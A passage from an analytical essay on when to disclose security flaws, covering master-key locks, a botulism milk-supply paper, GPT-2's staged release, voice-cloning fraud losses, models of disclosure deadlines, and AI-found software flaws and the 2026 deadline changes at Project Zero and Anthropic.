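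Blaze had spent the previous few months quietly telling locksmiths, police and security specialists. He published because he had some evidence that the details were circulating among criminals and thought a public warning would now do more good than harm. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, an essay on the reaction, Blaze (2003) reported that most of the angry letters he received from locksmiths complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He dismissed the letters as inconsistent.

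The complaints are compatible, though. Locksmiths, some burglars and generations of curious students could have known the method while the average tenant did not, and a story on the front page of the *New York Times* business section would reach many tenants. In effect, the locksmiths were claiming that *h* was small and *H* was large. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, supports the first complaint in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, writing that the techniques were more than a century old and that everyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys knew them.

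His account also supports Blaze's case against the trade. Blaze had heard that the industry had known about the attack for over fifty years and had never warned its customers, who kept buying vulnerable systems while better designs failed in the market. Princeton CITP's *Most Door Locks Insecure* adds that the lock maker Schlage had taught locksmiths a version of the attack. If a lock system lasts 25 years, an owner would have replaced it about twice in that half-century. Those were the cheapest times to switch to a resistant design, but because of the secrecy the owner knew of no reason to do so. A private warning from Blaze could not have helped, because the people he would have warned already knew and had done nothing.

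Cohen (2003), in a mailing-list reply also headed *Keep it secret, stupid!*, asked Blaze whether he had looked into what more secure locks cost to make and how often burglars used the various ways of breaking in. He was right to ask, since the answers would supply *c* and *h*, and Blaze's fact sheet and essay give no figure for either. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the owners of existing systems gained or lost from the publicity. The case for telling new buyers is much stronger, but they needed to know only that the weakness existed and which designs avoided it, not the method itself.

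### A cheap defence for milk

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, and estimated that it could poison several hundred thousand people. They proposed locks on tanks and trucks, security checks on staff, and a rapid test of milk before delivery. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* gives the cost of the test as 1 cent per gallon, while a Stanford article by Rigoglioso (2005) puts the necessary investment at 1 cent per half-gallon. At those rates, a household buying two gallons a week would pay about $1 to $2 a year.

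The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had planned to publish the paper in late May. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Health and Human Services, asked it not to, calling the paper "a road map for terrorists". He objected to its details about doses and weak points in the supply chain. Campbell, in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, counted more than 100 cases in which the journal had handled work on the most dangerous class of agents, and it had not refused, delayed or altered any of them on security grounds before this paper.

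After about a month of discussion, the journal published the paper without substantive changes (Check, *Bioterror paper gets online*, 2005). Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005), arguing that anyone with web access could already find the information in the paper that would matter to a terrorist. According to *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005), he also thought that open criticism makes an analysis more reliable, and that restricting the results to a few officials would exclude many people who could use them.

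Many of the government's guidelines for protecting food were voluntary, and Alberts also argued, in Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, that alerting the public and the states would help bring compliance up to 100 per cent. Wein likewise hoped that the public would press slow policy-makers to act. If the defence costs a cent or two per gallon, the tolerated-risk argument gives little reason for silence, because the defence is probably worth having whether or not the danger is widely known.

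The dairy industry disputed several parts of this. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association wrote in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006) that the Food and Drug Administration had alerted the industry to the threat in 2002. Since then, he said, companies had introduced seals that show whether anyone has opened a tanker, and had changed pasteurisation in ways that largely removed the danger. If he was right, the companies that had to pay for the defences already knew about the threat and were paying. Detlefsen had an interest in saying so, but Alberts also learned from officials during the month's delay that processing had improved since 2001, and he accepted that the country might be safer than the paper estimated.

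Detlefsen also pointed out that news of a danger can frighten people away from a safe product, a cost that the table above leaves out. He compared the milk story with the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, after which parents threw out apple juice and some farmers went bankrupt. A drop in milk sales would cost farmers money even if no terrorist read the paper and no dairy changed anything. He also doubted that organised terrorists, who could search the web for themselves, were the only readers who mattered. A disturbed person might see an idea in the news that he would never have looked for, and copy it.

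The price of a cent or two may not be the full cost of testing. The Center for Effective Government's *Homeland unsecured* quotes Wein and Liu as urging aggressive investment in a test that was rapid, sensitive and specific, so part of the cost of developing it was still to come. A test that is not specific raises false alarms, and good milk would be held up or destroyed each time. Testing still looked like better value than stockpiling enough antitoxin and ventilators for a large attack, which Wein and Liu called exorbitantly expensive.

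A health department spokesman said that if anything went wrong, his department and not the Academy would have to deal with it. That is a fair point about who bore the risk, though it doesn't show that the department was right about the risk itself. On the evidence from both sides, the paper's broad warning was easy to justify. Its detail is harder to defend as a way to build public pressure, since voters can ask for safer milk without knowing the weak points of the supply chain, and Wein had already described the threat in a newspaper essay that May.

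### Social habits and the release of GPT-2

Milk processors can install a test at a limited number of plants. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many defences against the misuse of AI are much harder to install, because AI automates things that people normally do, such as speaking and writing, so attackers can exploit ordinary interactions. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone in 2019, exploiting people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is calling. That habit is useful, and giving it up would make every call slightly more burdensome, even though nearly all calls are honest.

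OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a program that generated plausible text, raised the same problem in 2019. In February the company described the system but withheld the larger versions' trained weights, the numbers needed to run them, because it feared that people would mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the models in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, another term for coordinated disclosure in computer security. The largest version came out that November.

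Shevlane and Dafoe describe how the critics also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published its code, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher of the software company Salesforce first said such models were not dangerous, but when his team released one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication for only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months.

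The replication was good evidence that capable attackers could get such a model anyway. The comparison of delays is weaker, because a software company can often write a patch in a month, but no company could stop readers from being fooled by fake news in a month or even a year. Some researchers proposed warning society that text might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information as well. This burden is a continuing one, of the kind described at the start of the section, and it falls on everyone who reads. OpenAI should not necessarily have waited longer, since a delay helps only if somebody uses it to build a defence that people will accept.

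Software that detects AI output could spare readers this effort, but it has drawbacks. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening telephone calls would require surveillance and a great deal of computing. False alarms may be the biggest drawback. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank receives a million calls a month, 100 of them with faked voices, and that its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real callers. The bank would catch 95 fake calls and challenge nearly 10,000 honest customers, more than 100 for each fake it caught.

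### What cloned voices cost, and what it costs to check

Recent losses partly test the claim that social habits are expensive to defend. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-linked losses separately for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) reports that victims attributed $893 million in losses to AI, out of $20.9 billion in total. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-linked amount, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

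It is unclear how much of the $893 million involved cloned voices. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, and criminals carried it out through written chat as well as AI-generated video and audio of celebrities and executives. Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-assisted schemes in which criminals posed as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, using AI-written emails as well as cloned voices. "Distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, took more than $5 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's warning that criminals use cloned voices to authorise transfers by telephone, so the habit Shevlane and Dafoe described could still be exploited six years later.

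These are minimum figures, because a victim who never realises that a voice was fake cannot report it as fake. Even so, losses this small could explain why many people may not have changed their habits. The $5 million lost to distress scams is 5 cents per household across 100 million households. If the true losses were a hundred times as large, they would still be only $5 per household. No family would buy an expensive system to avoid that, but agreeing on a password for emergencies takes one conversation. A household can sensibly keep trusting voices in general, but not when a caller asks for money.

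The same reasoning applies to businesses, with larger sums. Suppose a company makes 1,000 large payments a year, and confirming each one through a second channel takes two employees ten minutes each. At $60 an hour, this costs $20,000 a year. If a successful fraud would cost $500,000, the checks pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of fraud by four percentage points. If the company checks only the 100 payments that go to new or altered accounts, the cost falls to $2,000, and a reduction of 0.4 percentage points is enough. Neither figure includes delays to urgent payments or the awkwardness of questioning the boss.

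SecureWorld recommends such checks for large transfers, but warns that calling back a "known" number is no longer reliable. The warning is fair for numbers that the caller supplies, but it seems too pessimistic for numbers taken from the company's own records, since cloning an executive's voice does not give a criminal control of the executive's telephone.

The FBI also promotes a defence that costs the public nothing. Its "Take a Beat" campaign, described in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, asks people to pause and look for signs of a scam before they act. The FBI's complaint figures do not show how many families or firms follow such advice, but another programme gives some idea of what a simple warning can achieve. In 2025 agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being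 cheated. The bureau estimates that this prevented $225.8 million in losses, or about $60,000 per person. That is an estimate of its own success, it concerns a different fraud, and it leaves out the cost of finding the victims. But the victims needed only one warning about one person, and did not have to become suspicious of everyone they met online.

Partial defences like these weaken the tolerated-risk argument considerably. In the original example, a complete repair costs 100. Suppose a partial one costs 8 and prevents 90 per cent of the harm. After publication, the owners would pay 8 and bear a remaining harm of 20, for a total of 28. If the flaw stayed obscure, the same defence would bring their total to 9, slightly less than the 10 they would bear without it. Publication therefore adds 19 to their total, compared with 90 when only the complete repair was available. Silence still gives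 the lower total, but a modest benefit from openness, such as reaching owners who would never have received a private warning, could outweigh the difference.

Even when a defence takes little effort, criminals can target people who have not adopted it, and the FBI reports that distress scams have already spread from imitating grandchildren to imitating other relatives and friends. Such defences work best when the harm depends on a specific step, such as a payment, where a short check inconveniences few people. For example, someone who publishes research on cloned voices can tell readers to confirm any request for money through another channel. Fake news has no such step, because it does its harm when people believe it, and checking everything they read would take most of the day.

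## How the threat of disclosure changes the speed of repair

A family can agree on a password this evening, but the users of a program have to wait for its vendor to write a patch. The vendor controls much of that wait because it decides how many programmers to take off other work and how much testing to do. If it expects the flaw to become public on a certain date, it has a reason to finish sooner, so whoever discovers the flaw can use the threat of disclosure to speed up the patch. The exposure model doesn't capture this effect because it treats the length of a private repair as fixed.

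### Why vendors are slow when left alone

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model the problem as a choice by two parties. A planner acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sets a protected period of *T* days. The vendor then chooses the day, *t*, on which it releases the patch. A faster repair costs the vendor more. A slower one costs the users more, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. The vendor bears only a share, λ, of the users' loss, for example through lost sales, so it tries to minimise:

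*C*(*t*) + λ*L*(*t*, *T*)

Here *C* is the cost of finishing the repair on day *t*, and *L* is the users' expected loss. The planner wants to minimise the cost to everyone:

*C*(*t*) + *L*(*t*, *T*)

The two expressions differ only in λ, so a vendor that bore the whole loss would release its patch on the best day for society even without a deadline. Vendors usually bear only part of the loss, and Arora and colleagues show that they typically release patches later than they should.

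An invented example shows how much later that could be. Suppose a repair that takes *t* days costs 50,000/*t*<sup>0.75</sup>, so a ten-day repair costs about 8,900 and a hundred-day repair about 1,600. Suppose also that users lose 25*y*² if attackers can use the flaw for *y* days before the patch, and that attackers are equally likely to find the flaw on any of 250 days.

If attackers find the flaw on day *s*, they can use it for *t* − *s* days. Adding up the loss for each possible *s*, with a chance of 1 in 250 per day, gives an expected loss of *t*³/30 when the patch comes before disclosure. An extra day of repair time then saves about 37,500/*t*<sup>1.75</sup> in repair costs and adds about *t*²/10 to users' losses. These are equal when *t*<sup>3.75</sup> is 375,000, so the best repair time for society is about 31 days.

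A vendor with a λ of 0.1 counts only a tenth of the users' loss. Left alone, it stops when *t*<sup>3.75</sup> is 3,750,000, after about 57 days. Waiting the extra 26 days saves it about 1,400 in repair costs but raises the users' expected loss by about 5,100. With a λ of 0.01, the vendor would take about 105 days.

An expensive repair justifies some extra time, but not in proportion to its cost. Doubling the repair cost moves the best time from 31 days to about 37, because the users' loss grows with the cube of the delay and soon outweighs the savings. On these figures, a vendor that says a repair is twice as hard as usual has a case for about an extra week.

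### How short should the deadline be?

The planner in the model can only choose when to disclose the flaw, not order a patch for day 31. A deadline after day 57 has no effect on the vendor with a λ of 0.1, which would have finished by then anyway. A deadline before day 31 demands a faster patch than society would want even from a vendor that always obeyed. The table gives the best deadline, which is between those days, assuming that any attackers who have not already found the flaw learn of it on the day of disclosure.

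| Protected period | Vendor releases the patch | Users' expected loss | Total, with repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instant disclosure) | Day 26 | 16,450 | 20,840 |
| 20 days | Day 34 | 6,100 | 9,610 |
| 31 days | Day 41 | 4,210 | 7,320 |
| 39 days | Day 45 | 3,970 | 6,830 |
| 57 days or more | Day 57 | 6,050 | 8,480 |

The best deadline is about 39 days. It reduces users' loss by a third compared with no deadline, even though the vendor misses it by six days. Instant disclosure produces the fastest patch but by far the largest loss, because attackers know about the flaw for all 26 days the vendor takes to fix it. Any deadline shorter than about 24 days is worse than no deadline. The speed of the patch is therefore a poor measure of how well a disclosure policy works.

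Whether the vendor meets the deadline depends on how the damage builds up. With a loss of 25*y*², the first few days of exposure do little harm, so the vendor can run over without much loss. If each exposed day did the same damage, running over would do much more harm. On day 39 there is only a 16 per cent chance that attackers already have the flaw, so another day of secret delay does users an average of 16 per cent of the damage that a day's delay after disclosure would do. A vendor facing that jump has a strong reason to finish on the deadline. Arora and colleagues find that the patch and the disclosure do sometimes coincide.

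The vendor also has to believe the threat. When day 39 arrives in the example, the patch is only six days away, and keeping quiet until then would save the users about 860, more than a fifth of their expected loss, so a planner who cares about the users will want to grant an extension. But a vendor that expects an extension will go back to taking 57 days, and the users will lose more than under the strict deadline. Announcing one rule for all flaws in advance makes the threat more believable, because breaking the rule for one vendor would then weaken the pressure on every other. A short extension for a vendor that can show a nearly finished patch weakens the rule less than an open-ended one.

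### Slow users, poor patches and work-arounds

In the model, the protected period should generally be longer when users are slow to install patches. Rushing a patch is expensive, and the patch is worth less if few people install it. Suppose half the users never install the patch and lose the same amount whenever it comes out. Rushing then helps only the other half, and the best repair time in the example rises from 31 days to 37, just as if the repair cost had doubled. If attackers can learn the flaw by studying the patch, waiting has a further benefit, because an early patch puts everyone who ignores it in danger sooner.

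Arora and colleagues extend the model so that the vendor chooses the quality of the patch and more users install a better one, and they find that a longer protected period does not always improve quality. A vendor that gets 90 days instead of 45 can spend the extra time testing, or it can start 45 days later. It may choose to start later because it pays for the testing but receives only part of the benefit. Vendors may still reasonably object that deadlines lead to careless patches, since people avoid installing a patch that crashes their computers.

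Some users can protect themselves before there is a patch, if they know about the flaw. The administrator of a company network might switch off the faulty feature, for example. Such work-arounds make early disclosure less harmful. Arora and colleagues find that work-arounds also give the planner more leverage over the vendor, so the best protected period is shorter. The total cost to society can still rise, because users who can apply a work-around impose a cost on those who can't.

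Disclosure can reduce users' total exposure while increasing it for those who cannot apply a work-around. Suppose there are 100 users, the patch is ten days away, and there is a 16 per cent chance that attackers already have the flaw. Under secrecy, the expected exposure is 160 user-days (100 users for ten days, times 0.16). If 90 users can apply a work-around at once, disclosure reduces the total to 100 user-days, but the other ten users bear all of it, up from 16 user-days under secrecy. If only 70 can apply it, the total rises to 300. Disclosure reduces total exposure here only if fewer than 16 of the 100 users lack the work-around. Those users may also wait longer for the patch, since a vendor whose biggest customers are already safe has less to lose by delaying it.

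A discoverer who knows of a work-around should consider who can use it. Large companies may have staff who can change a setting the same day, while a dentist's surgery or a household may not hear of the flaw until the patch installs automatically. Publishing early to help the companies shifts the risk to people who had no say in the decision.

### When a deadline produces no patch

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, find that a finite deadline can lead to no patch at all when a repair is expensive and the vendor's own loss is small. The public and attackers then learn of the flaw when no patch is available.

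Two of the assumptions behind the 39-day deadline are that the cost of repair falls towards zero if the vendor takes long enough, and that the users' loss keeps growing for as long as the flaw stays open. If both hold, any vendor that bears even a small share of the loss will eventually find it cheaper to write the patch. Either assumption could be wrong. Even a slow repair may require a firm to rehire people who understand an old product, and the vendor's loss may stop growing once the customers who were going to leave have left.

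A disclosure deadline can lead a vendor to write no patch when it would otherwise have written a slow one. In an invented example, a vendor can write a patch in 45 days for 4,000 or in 150 days for 1,000. If the flaw becomes public before there is a patch, the vendor permanently loses customers worth 2,500. If disclosure comes after 150 days, the vendor spends 1,000 to avoid that loss. If it comes after 45 days, the vendor would have to spend 4,000 to avoid losing 2,500, so it lets the deadline pass. After that, a patch would earn it nothing, so it has no reason to spend even the 1,000.

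The two papers are therefore compatible, and they apply to different vendors. A firm that sells a popular browser loses more the longer a known flaw stays open, so a deadline should make it hurry. A firm that stopped selling a cheap camera five years ago may lose nothing more by leaving a flaw open. Before setting a deadline, whoever finds a flaw can ask whether the vendor still sells the product and still employs anyone who could repair it. If not, the people to warn are the camera's owners, who need to know only that they should unplug it.

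A planner could also raise λ directly, for instance by making vendors liable for some of their users' losses. In the first example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 would shorten the unprompted repair from 57 days to 37. This would help users more than the best deadline does, without giving attackers any information. But someone who finds a flaw can't change liability law alone, so setting a deadline is the more practical option for them.

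### How vendors and attackers respond

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested whether disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, an online source of information on software flaws, and estimated the chance that a vendor that had not yet released a patch would do so at any given moment. Disclosure raised that chance by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors, whose code anyone can read, responded faster than other vendors.

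Suppose a vendor has a 1 per cent chance of finishing a repair on any given day, so the average wait is 100 days. If disclosure raises the chance to 2.5 per cent, the average wait falls to 40 days. Some of the measured effect may have another cause, because flaws were not disclosed at random. A flaw may become public because criminals have started using it, and the vendor would then have hurried even without disclosure.

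Even if the whole effect is real, it does not justify publishing at once. Suppose, in the exposure model, that attackers would need 500 days on average to find the flaw and the vendor has a 1 per cent chance each day of finishing the repair. Secrecy then leaves users exposed for about 17 days on average, while immediate publication leaves them exposed for 40, even though the repair is two and a half times as fast. Publication reduces exposure only if attackers would otherwise find the flaw in less than about 150 days on average. A deadline is more promising because the vendor can hurry while the flaw is still secret. It works best if the discoverer is willing to publish when it expires but seldom has to.

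McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, examined the effect of deadlines. Three organisations that find or buy flaws, Rapid7, Google's security team and the Zero Day Initiative, had recently set deadlines of between 45 and 182 days, after which they might publish a flaw whether or not it had a patch. McQueen and his co-authors found strong evidence that the Zero Day Initiative's 182-day deadline made vendors patch faster, and judged that it might be practical for many products. It also led to more announcements of unpatched flaws, as one would expect if some vendors miss the deadline or give up. The evidence on deadlines of 45 and 60 days was only indirect, and it suggested that they might not be practical.

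These findings are much stronger evidence for setting a deadline than for any particular length. The 39-day optimum calculated above depends on invented loss figures and could easily be 60 or 150 days for a different product. The evidence also predates AI tools that can find flaws and help repair them, and both abilities affect how much time a vendor should get.

Disclosure also affects how attackers behave. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws made public through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target systems, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. A summary from Temple University adds that the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers struck earlier and more intensely, but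 lost interest in the flaw sooner.

Although the total number of attacks is unchanged, they can do more damage if they come early, because fewer computers have the patch in the first week than in the tenth. But a vendor that hurries can shorten the time computers are exposed. The study does not show which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between a program that updates itself overnight and one whose updates a hospital has to test before installing.

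Patches also affect attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*) found that patching a secret flaw caused attacks to spike and then decline, while patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. So a vendor that meets its deadline still sets off a race between attackers and users who have not yet installed the patch. Slow installation gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw, which supports the model's result on slow adoption.

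### Pressure without the details

A discoverer can embarrass a vendor without helping attackers very much. Dark Reading's *Researchers, vendors try to strike 'artful balance'* describes how TippingPoint, a security company that paid researchers for flaws, dealt with slow vendors. The researchers had promised not to reveal a flaw before the patch, so TippingPoint instead published a list of the number and severity of each slow vendor's unpatched flaws and the dates it had reported them. Customers could see, for example, that a vendor had left a serious flaw open for six months, but attackers still had to find the flaw themselves.

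The list tells attackers which vendors' products are worth searching. This attention hazard is larger for a firm that makes one small program than for one that makes hundreds. But most of the pressure on a vendor comes from customers learning that it is slow, and they can learn that without any technical detail. If the list works, a planner gets some of the benefit of a deadline without publishing a usable flaw. The list may not be enough by itself. TippingPoint's programme, the Zero Day Initiative, later adopted the 182-day deadline, so some vendors were presumably still slow despite the list.

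The same approach could work outside software wherever customers can choose a competitor. In the dispute over master-keyed locks, a list of makers that knowingly sold vulnerable systems would have pressured the trade without explaining how to copy a key. But it would have done little for buildings that already had these locks, because the makers had no cheap way to repair them.

This pressure works only if someone can make the repair and loses something by delaying it. That is usually true in software and in parts of biosecurity. A company that sells synthetic DNA can improve its screening, so someone who finds a gap could reasonably give the company a deadline to fix it. Milk processors could install tests, and Wein hoped that publicity would make policymakers act.

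A dangerous change to a virus has no equivalent of a software vendor. Vaccine makers did not create the weakness and lose no customers by failing to fix it, so in the model's terms λ is close to zero, and the cost of repair is enormous. A government has more reason to act and can pay for the work, but it cannot get a clinical trial's result in a month, however embarrassed it is. A threat to publish by a deadline is also hard to believe when publication might cause an epidemic. Scientists may still have good reasons to publish such a finding, for example because other laboratories need it to watch for the same change in nature. But they cannot justify publication as a way to speed up a repair unless they can name who would make it and how much faster that party could work.

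## Software flaws found by AI, where discovery can outrun repair

Someone can repair most software flaws, which is why software is the standard example of a quick, cheap fix. This was still true of some programs in 2026. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public log of a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, lists four flaws in FreeType, a program that draws text on screens. The maintainers closed each one within four days. Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took between 84 and 101 days to close each of four flaws in its products. By 2026, AI models were finding flaws much faster than people could check and repair them, so a patch that takes an afternoon to write may wait months.

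### How long vendors have had

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from that October it would publish software flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, and this policy still applies. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre sets a deadline because, if nobody published responsibly, people who found flaws would often feel they had to release the details themselves to force a repair. A shorter deadline would not realistically help, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. The centre publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

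Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and users then had 30 days to install it before the team published the details. If the vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. If the vendor missed the 90-day deadline, the team usually published without waiting the extra 30 days. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the industry had largely converged on 90 days, though the Zero Day Initiative allows 120.

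A patch from one company often has to pass through another before it reaches users. A chip maker can finish a repair months before phone makers include it in an update. Willis (2025) called this delay the "upstream patch gap" when announcing a trial by Project Zero. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team has announced which vendor and product it affects and when the deadline expires. A phone maker that sees the notice can ask the chip maker about the flaw. The team gives no technical details, and Willis denied that the notice would help attackers.

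A commenter in a forum thread on the change, *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), disagreed and argued that a small, stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security. Anyone can read those changes, so an attacker who knows that one of them repairs a flaw can quickly work out which. This is a good objection for such projects, but it applies less to a company that keeps its code private and makes thousands of changes a month.

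### From a candidate flaw to a patch

Anthropic, an AI company, uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, is unusually good at this. Anthropic's published totals for the year to 2 November 2026 show where the backlog forms.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
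| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The models produced an average of about 3,200 candidate flaws a month, and maintainers patched about 50. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they checked, so false alarms explain little of the difference. Human checking is the slowest step before a report goes out. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, although maintainers already knew about some of the rest. It sent another 3,225 reports without an outside check, sometimes at maintainers' request, so maintainers must weed out the false ones.

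The 629 patches amount to 12 per cent of the reports. The share should rise, because patches take time and many reports may be recent. But a patch on this list may not have reached many users.

A backlog of flaw reports can form quickly. While Anthropic staff were validating and submitting their first flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed it. A Mozilla researcher encouraged the staff to send everything in bulk, without validating each case. Mozilla has paid engineers who can sort through that many reports, but many smaller projects lack them.

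People who work on repairs disagree about how bad the overload is. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, a specialist in coordinated disclosure, said that security teams were well past being able to "patch faster". Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, expected maintainers to burn out and give up. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

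Her evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a team that sends carefully tested reports, and the log lists only a few for each volunteer project, so it does not show what happens when a volunteer receives fifty at once. Most of the flaws in the log that were slow to be fixed are in large companies' products. Of the six flaws past their deadline on 3 November, five were in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

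Large vendors don't seem to have slowed down much, though. Of the 46 flaws in the 2026 log that were at least 90 days old by that date, vendors had closed 37 (80 per cent) within 90 days. Project Zero (2019) reported the same for 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 per cent) in the years from 2015. The products differ and 46 is a small number, so the two figures are compatible with no change.

The evidence that attackers now find the same flaws sooner is weaker. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no number. *Expanding Transparency* reports that Google's reward programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but AI has probably raised the total number of reports too, so the share that are duplicates may not have risen much. Neither company has published a rediscovery rate comparable to the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues counted in 2017. Faster rediscovery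 is still plausible, because many people now search with similar models.

### Two changes of policy in November 2026

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it had been patched, and would no longer add 30 days for users to install the patch. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. She argued that AI helps attackers find flaws and work out from a patch what it repairs. She now treats the time from patch to attack as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and no longer had time to negotiate over each one.

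Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) appeared three days later. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the company will cut its 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. It argues that the 90-day period was based on the assumptions that repairs moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the flaw, and that neither is still true. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a vendor that is making progress. Both organisations aim for seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy then protects very little.

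Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether severity should affect disclosure dates. Project Zero ignores it because a flaw's severity affects the damage, not the chance that an attacker finds it. Bugcrowd's figures, from before AI search, suggest that the most severe flaws are harder to find. A better argument for ignoring severity is that if each exposed day of a severe flaw does ten times the damage, secrecy and publication both do ten times the harm, so the better date stays the same. Severity does matter when a vendor cannot repair everything in time, and Anthropic's two periods then give the vendor a reason to repair the worst flaws first.

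### When a 30-day deadline helps

The exposure model can show how faster discovery changes the choice of deadline. Suppose a vendor with a 90-day deadline releases its patch on day 90. With a 30-day deadline, it might hurry and release the patch on day 30. If it can't, attackers learn of the flaw by day 30 at the latest and can use it until the patch arrives on day 90. The last column below gives the share of such vendors that would have to hurry for the shorter deadline to reduce average exposure. The figures are illustrative.

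| Average time for attackers to find the flaw | Exposed days, 90-day deadline | Exposed days, 30-day deadline met | Exposed days, 30-day deadline missed | Share that must meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 days | 7.6 | 0.9 | 60.9 | 89% |
| 100 days | 30.7 | 4.1 | 64.1 | 56% |
| 30 days | 61.5 | 11.0 | 71.0 | 16% |

When attackers need 500 days, the shorter deadline saves about 7 exposed days if the vendor meets it and adds about 53 if not, so nearly nine vendors in ten would have to meet it to reduce exposure overall. When attackers need only 100 days, a little over half would be enough. The case for a shorter deadline is therefore strong when discovery is faster, provided that vendors can respond. It weakens if publishing a flaw attracts more attackers. If each day after publication does twice as much damage as a day when only a few attackers know, the required share of vendors in the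 middle row rises from 56 to 78 per cent.

By 3 November, 84 flaws in Project Zero's log had been with vendors for at least 30 days. Vendors had closed 18 of them within 30 days, soon enough to meet either deadline. More than half of the fixes for the other 66 would have to arrive much sooner for a 30-day deadline to be worthwhile in the middle row. McQueen and his colleagues had already raised doubts about deadlines as short as 45 days.

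Part of the delay recorded in the log may be avoidable. Apple closed eight flaws on 26 October, and Samsung's mobile division closed five on 6 October, after waits that differed by as much as 16 days. These vendors seem to release repairs in batches, so part of the wait is for the next release rather than for the repair to be written. A company could shorten that part by releasing updates more often, although it would have to test more releases and interrupt users more often.

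A deadline helps much less when a project has too few people. If its maintainers can repair five flaws a month but receive ten, then once the queue has built up, five flaws a month will become public without a patch, whether the deadline is 30 days or 90. Such a project needs fewer reports, more people, or patches that are nearly ready to use. Anthropic includes a candidate patch where it can and tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch.

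Agreeing on a pace carries a hidden risk, because the deadline only starts when the report goes out. If attackers need 100 days on average to find a flaw, the chance that they find it within a 30-day protected period is 26 per cent. If the flaw has already waited 120 days for someone to check it, the chance that they have found it by the end of that period is 78 per cent. A finder with thousands of unreported flaws runs the same risk as a slow vendor, but no published deadline applies to the finder. Sending unchecked reports would start repairs sooner, but it would also waste maintainers' time on false alarms.

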